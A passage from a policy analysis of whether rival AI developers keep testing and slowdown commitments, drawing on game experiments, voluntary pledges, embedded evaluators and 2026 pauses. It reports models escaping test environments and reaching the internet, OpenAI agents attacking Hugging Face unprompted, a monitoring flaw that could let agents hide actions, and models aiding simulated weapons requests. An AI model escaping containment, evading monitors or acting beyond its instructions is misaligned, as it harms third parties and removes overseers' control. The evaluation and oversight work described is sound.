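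From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that the 90% group would act more safely than the 60% group, but the data did not support it. Participants who took more risk in a separate gambling task did not choose unsafe development more often.

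The failed prediction is weaker evidence against the belief threshold than it appears, because the range from 0.515 to 0.921 assumes that each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Real participants could mix safe and unsafe moves. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and one player is always safe. If its rival makes a single unsafe move, the rival finishes half a step ahead and has only a 10% chance of losing its winnings. The rival's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if it had always been safe. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Domingos and Han compare is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

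This is another example of the partial-breach problem. At 60%, an assessor who compared only full compliance with full defection would have found a safe equilibrium, but a small breach destroys it. At 90%, the prediction is wrong even with the wider set of strategies. When successful strategies spread strongly in the researchers' evolutionary model, it predicts unsafe play about 2% of the time, far below the 56% they observed. The model came closer to the data only when they allowed for a lot of random behaviour.

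The rival's most recent choice was the best predictor of a participant's next one. Participants' odds of making an unsafe choice more than doubled after the rival had made one. This fits the idea that one breach can lead to another, but it is a correlation, and the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just made safe choices, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe choice. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the relationship was, if anything, reversed. This experiment alone is not enough for an assessor to assume that a lab which falls behind will be the first to break an agreement.

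### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with people at 56%. Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk:

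| Maximum risk | People (from round 2) | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 56% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but Pham and colleagues found that its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, but it was little help in predicting this model's choices.

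The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there was no matching two-player race for comparison.

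The models' understanding of the game is also doubtful. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each choice, the share of its choices that were unsafe rose from 52% to 61%. They did not report the same test for the larger models.

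Instructions had a much stronger effect. Telling a model that it was playing an executive with a high appetite for risk, instead of a very low one, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results of such a simulation therefore depend heavily on how its designer describes the players. They are poor evidence of what a company would do and shouldn't replace an estimate of that company's payoffs.

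### How far the results carry over to AI companies

No experiment described here tested people in the position of a frontier developer's chief executive. The prize in the AI-race experiment was worth £2, and the session took about 20 minutes. The Texas students could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours. A frontier developer decides over months or years, with billions of dollars at stake, and its chief executive answers to a board and investors.

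It is still reasonable to use the results. Effort fell in the weakest-link game because players doubted one another, and expertise does not remove that doubt, since a well-advised board still has to guess what its rivals will do. Crawford adds that the pattern persists, and may strengthen, when people learn to expect it. Attitudes to risk explained little in either the stag hunts or the AI race, so whether a board is more cautious or bolder than a student may matter less than one would expect.

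Several differences suggest that companies could do better than the participants. Lab leaders can talk to each other, which the weakest-link and stag-hunt players could not do, and Charness found that messages could greatly increase cooperation in a stag hunt. Companies also know who their rivals are, expect to deal with them again, and can write contracts or invite auditors. The fixed pairs in Texas had only the expectation of meeting again, which seems to have been enough for most of them.

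Other differences have the opposite effect. Participants all had the same payoffs and knew exactly what they were. In the AI race experiment they saw every move their rival made, while a developer may not learn for months that a rival has skipped its tests. A disaster in that experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment may overstate the reward for being safe.

Much of the decline in cooperation came as players watched others defect and adjusted over several rounds. Companies may make only a few decisions of this kind before one matters a great deal, so first-round choices could be the better guide. In the game with the running example's payoffs, 47% of players cooperated in the first round, compared with 20% in the eighth. The first-round figure is more encouraging but still far short of the 75% confidence that would make testing worthwhile.

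## The record of promises to test models and report the results

Since 2023, AI developers have repeatedly promised governments that they will test their models, let outsiders examine them, and publish the results. These promises require only effort, disclosure or a short delay, so they are much easier to keep than a promise to slow down.

A kept promise is weak evidence that a developer is reliable if keeping it required almost no sacrifice. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that developer B is reliable, meaning it would keep a testing agreement, and then looks at how B treated an earlier promise. The numbers here are illustrative. If keeping that promise required little sacrifice, a reliable developer might do so 95% of the time and an unreliable one 90%. Seeing B keep it then raises the assessor's confidence only to 51%, while seeing B break it lowers confidence to 33%.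 If keeping it required a substantial sacrifice and the probabilities are 90% and 30%, a kept promise raises confidence to 75%, the belief threshold in the running example.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

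- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests
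- research risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its next model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two scorers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

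| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
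| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average is 53%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages come out right only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies did best where compliance also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. OpenAI, the top scorer, got the point for reporting its models' capabilities but not the one for reporting their limitations. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling, though many of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

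Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The next lowest scores were for rewarding reports of flaws, with an average of 34%.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its word, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better.

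Most of this compliance therefore seems to involve little sacrifice. A developer that publishes its model's capabilities does better by complying alone (S) than it would if no developer complied (P). It would keep that promise even without an agreement, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do when S is smaller than P.

### The Seoul commitments and the late reports

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models and which risks they would consider intolerable. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu is Chinese, so this group was wider than the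 one that signed the accord of 2026. The companies were to set their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. (They also promised to stop in extreme cases, which is a costlier kind of promise.)

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists published frameworks from at least eight of the 16: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Publishing a framework takes some staff time but doesn't delay any release, so publication is still weak evidence.

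Developers have been less dependable about reports on individual models. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It published the model card, which describes the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it did not publish a model card until August.

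The reaction was mostly verbal. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The promise carried no penalty, so embarrassment was the main consequence of breaking it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published safety reports when they released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out without one. Google and xAI also eventually produced the missing documents. This suggests that the three lapses in five months did not each make the next one easier, because the companies still complying would have stopped if the agreement had been unravelling.

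The lapses may also have clustered because all three companies were hurrying to release models in the same competitive months. Three cases are too few to tell whether the companies imitated one another or responded to the same pressure. The continued reporting is not very reassuring either, because a developer gains so little by skipping a report that it may not care whether its rivals publish theirs. By the earlier arithmetic, the lapses should lower an assessor's confidence more than the continued reporting raises it.

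OpenAI's reason for omitting the GPT-4.1 report points to a gap that a testing agreement would have to close. If each developer decides which of its models count as frontier models, it can skip a report and still claim to comply.

### Testing by governments and by rivals

At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

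Access then improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Most of the parties had started slowly, but cooperation had not generally collapsed.

This is weaker support for agreements among rivals than it seems. Each developer dealt with a government separately, and could gain expert testing and official goodwill whether or not its competitors took part. The institutes also had no power to block a release, so a bad result need not have reduced the developer's sales. Few companies went this far. As of the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited only two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing non-public information with a government.

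In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results on the same day in August. Some findings were unflattering to the company that did the testing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better. Anthropic also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of whether they would make false statements, and that some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) worked better on Claude than on OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* adds that Anthropic admitted its test set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

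Both companies risked some embarrassment, and each gave its rival material the rival could have used in a sales pitch. But all the tested models were already public, so neither company delayed a release. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out after the tests and were not included. The exercise shows that two close rivals can agree on access and publish criticism of each other, but not that either would hold back a finished model while the other examined it.

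The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is a more permanent channel between rivals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies scored highest in the White House study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet their commitments. But its members are also mostly large firms with more staff to document what they do, so membership may explain little of the gap.

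The study also shows that joining a forum can mean little. All 16 companies got the point for belonging to one, because all had joined a consortium run by the US institute. Only seven got the point for belonging to one that shares information on risks, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum. Nine got the point for sharing information with other companies.

By 2026, developers were giving outsiders access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce while reasoning. These four direct competitors accepted similar scrutiny at about the same time, months before the White House accord. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, in June and September.

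### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei went further and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Since Anthropic's promise didn't depend on anyone else's, the company evidently either expected to be no worse off if it alone had evaluators or counted on its rivals to follow.

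Anthropic acted on the promise within weeks. On 18 September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work.

OpenAI had already run a similar pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The next table compares the pilot's terms, from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*,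 with METR's terms at Anthropic, from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| | Pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR |
| Length | Three weeks | Ongoing |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
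| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | METR's findings, which Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Can evaluators reveal that the company redacted something? | No | Yes |

The pilot ended a month before Altman's pledge, so it can't count as fulfilling that pledge. It does show that OpenAI could give outsiders access to sensitive systems without disrupting its work too badly. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness about redactions in future.

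Promises to report test results become harder to keep when publication could help competitors. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later made some concessions, but the conflict arose again over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

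That reason is plausible, and METR used its right to tell readers how much was missing. In its spring report on four companies, by contrast, METR said it had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The spring report covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, while the autumn one covered research speed, which is much closer to what the companies compete over. Two reports are not enough to establish a pattern, but an assessor should expect disclosure to shrink as the subject gets closer to a developer's commercial advantage. Rivals deciding whether to trust Anthropic have METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

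The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that the two companies have also run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore appears to fail the letter's first condition. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

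Access also varies between evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, two developers can both claim to have embedded evaluators even if only one lets them publish.

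### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September extended part of this idea to six companies by including an external auditor as one of its four layers of control. The first layer is internal monitoring during both training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It includes making sure that models don't hack into other systems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord's layer on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The companies so already had reason to tighten these controls, whatever their rivals did.

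The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and still comply. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this "self-policing" with the June order on government review.

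The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing an industry standards body in September. Business Today reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver from the government so that companies could coordinate on safety, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three companies could work together without one. If Lehane is right, fear of antitrust law is a weaker excuse for not agreeing on common tests.

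The companies agreed on target dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, two months after the signing. The first dates, for the internal team and the auditor, fall at the end of December. Reuters reported that the companies are also to announce by then how they will put their internal controls into practice, and to have minimum standards for those controls a month later. As of 4 December, none of these dates had passed, so the accord has no record of compliance yet.

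Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed the accord, so if either hires an auditor, that is only weak evidence of the accord's influence. It would be stronger evidence if Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia hired one. In either case, an assessor should find out who pays the auditor, what it can see, and whether it can publish an unfavourable finding without the company's permission. A company could meet the December date with little risk by hiring an auditor that has little access and no right to publish.

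## The record of promises to stop or slow down

A developer that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so keeping a promise to slow down is better evidence of reliability than publishing a test report. Developers have made few such promises, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known one before it had required the company to stop.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic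 "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The pledge did not depend on what other developers did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

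Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

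This is an argument that S, the payoff for complying alone, is smaller than P, the payoff when everyone defects. It also removes the usual moral reason for complying alone, because Anthropic thinks a lone pause could harm the public as well as the company.

The timing suggests that the pledge was becoming more likely to constrain Anthropic. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid a pause.

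Critics disagreed more about how to judge the change than about what had changed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on its own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks. But he credits the company for its honesty, since withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it silently. Others can also detect an open withdrawal immediately.

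Whether the change weakens a possible agreement depends on the game. In the running example with liability, developer B needs to be 75% confident that A will test, so B would test if it believed an unconditional pledge from A. Without liability, T is 12, so B would gain 2 by skipping tests while A kept its pledge. An unconditional pledge therefore reassures a rival in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival gains by exploiting it, so a promise that depends on the rival's conduct works better.

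### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful, and if they are not

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

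| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
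| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a developer is most tempted to abandon a safety measure. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. Rivals therefore have the least information about Anthropic's plans when they most need it. A competitor can also end a delay under the first commitment just by catching up.

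Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set internal triggers for stronger safeguards and firmly committed to halt or withhold deployment if those safeguards were missing. This description fits Anthropic's policy before the February revision. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had also let itself lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He welcomes the openness of such a condition but points out that it relaxes a commitment instead of improving protection.

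An assessor reading a developer's framework should check what the developer will do under it if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards. The developer may promise to stop anyway, reserve the right to relax its own safeguards, or leave the question open. The assessor should also check who decides that the rival's safeguards are inadequate, since a developer that makes this judgement itself can use the rival's conduct as an excuse.

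### How matching rivals can preserve either outcome

A conditional strategy is a plan in which a player's action depends on what the others do. Examples include the grim trigger and a promise to match a rival's safeguards. If two developers match each other and both start by testing, or both start by skipping the tests, they will continue that way because each sees the other doing the same.

A promise to match can still help them escape from joint skipping if one is willing to go first. Suppose A promises to start testing one quarter after B does. With the running example's illustrative payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8 a quarter, B has three possible results:

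- If B keeps skipping, and so does A, B gets 6 every quarter, worth 30.
- If B starts testing and A follows, B gets 0 for one quarter and 10 in every later one, worth 40.
- If B starts testing, A breaks its promise and B goes back to skipping, B gets 0 for one quarter and 6 after that, worth 24.

B should go first if it thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that A will follow. That is half the 75% it needs when both must choose once and at the same time. A also has a reason to keep its promise, since it gets 10 by testing alongside B and 8 by skipping.

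Anthropic's second commitment is harder to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If five labs adopted the same wording, each would be bound only once it had strong evidence about the other four. All five could skip the tests indefinitely without breaking a promise.

The standard of evidence in each promise also affects how long compliance lasts. One developer may promise to comply unless it has evidence that its rival has stopped, and another to comply only if it has strong evidence that its rival is complying. With perfect information, the two promises are equivalent. Suppose two developers are both complying, but each has a 5% chance per quarter of receiving false evidence of a breach and an 80% chance of receiving strong evidence of compliance (again, illustrative numbers). If one stops complying, the other follows. Joint compliance has a 66% chance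 of lasting a year if both comply unless they see evidence of a breach, but only a 17% chance if both require strong evidence of compliance.

Anthropic's clause is the stricter kind, and the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation in the appendix applies. To reduce such uncertainty, Mengesha proposes that developers file their "if-then" plans with a public authority in advance, so that rivals could see the reasoning as well as the trigger.

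### Calls to slow down in July and September 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask for a pause, and the employees' signatures did not commit any company to one.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. They disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, thought the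 statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This helps because each company now knows that senior people at the others are worried, although it still can't be sure that the others will slow down.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment.

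His plan had three steps: outside evaluators in each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step let others watch Anthropic but did not slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depended on others.

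Other leaders replied the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. None of these replies included a limit on the pace of development or a date, so they are open to Aumann's objection that a party may make such a promise whether or not it intends to keep it.

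David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements would look like a bid for favourable regulation. He and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will pull ahead. By his reasoning, even a perfect agreement among American labs could slow development only for a limited time.

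### Which developers paused, and for how long

Two companies restrained their own work in the second half of 2026:

| Developer and month | What it did | Reason it gave | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused frontier training efforts | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Over, since OpenAI was training again by September |
| OpenAI, September | Stopped training its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Ended on 1 October after 11 days |
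| Anthropic, November | Delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment | Continuing, with a start planned for January |
| Anthropic, November | Began a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | To slow the process by which AI improves itself | Continuing |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources to safety in August. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring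 and shutdown systems, and resumed training.

OpenAI did not disclose that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still on hold for three weeks after it resumed, twice as long as the pause itself. OpenAI did not breach any commitment, because it had not promised its rivals anything about when it would resume, but a pacing agreement could not rely on such announcements.

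Anthropic described its delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security or safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

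Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues, and the company plans to extend the pretraining delay if its security and safety measures are not good enough in January. Moving so many people is harder to reverse than a schedule change, and many employees would notice if it hadn't happened.

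Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it reports that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that the company postponed something. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could in principle check the dates.

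Anthropic continued to sell new products despite the delay. According to Tech Trenches, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Its share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain the rise, but investors did not obviously treat the delay as a serious loss.

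As of 4 December 2026, the developers had announced no joint commitment on the speed of AI development. The White House accord's target dates, as Reuters reported them, do not cover it either. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Ya Libnan reports that Hassabis has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI. These are proposals for governments or the industry to adopt, and none yet limits a rival developer.

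### Why a pause is not proof of an agreement

A developer may pause because continuing would hurt it, whatever its rivals do. Suppose a month of training is worth 5 to a developer, but training with a known security hole carries an expected loss of 8. Training would leave it 3 worse off, so it stops. Once it repairs the hole, the expected loss falls to 1. Training would now leave it 4 better off, so it starts again.

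OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern well. Both pauses followed failures of its own containment, and the second ended when it had finished its repairs. OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of earlier failures, and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not visibly hold back in return. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second pause began.

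OpenAI says this pause set it back against its competitors. That is plausible, but such a pause can still be in a developer's own interest if carrying on would have done it more harm.

Anthropic's November delay is a partial exception. No incident prompted it, which shows that developers can slow down before something has gone wrong. But Anthropic had its own reasons in this case too, since better security protects its model weights from theft, and a poorly aligned model could damage the company as well as the public.

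Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices bring commercial benefits. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If restraint attracts researchers, it raises S, the payoff for complying alone, and may make an agreement less necessary. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice partly to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters for recruiting. He also argues that Anthropic's effort to stay near the front leads other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence.

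Anthropic has tried a 14-day waiting period on its own but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. One explanation is that it thinks about 14 days is worthwhile alone but would accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too. That would mean it prefers everyone waiting longer to no one doing so (R is larger than P), but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic also prefers this to being the only one that doesn't wait longer (R is larger than T). Anthropic may also want to test a short wait first, and Sacks would say that it wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford.

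### What would count as evidence of an agreement

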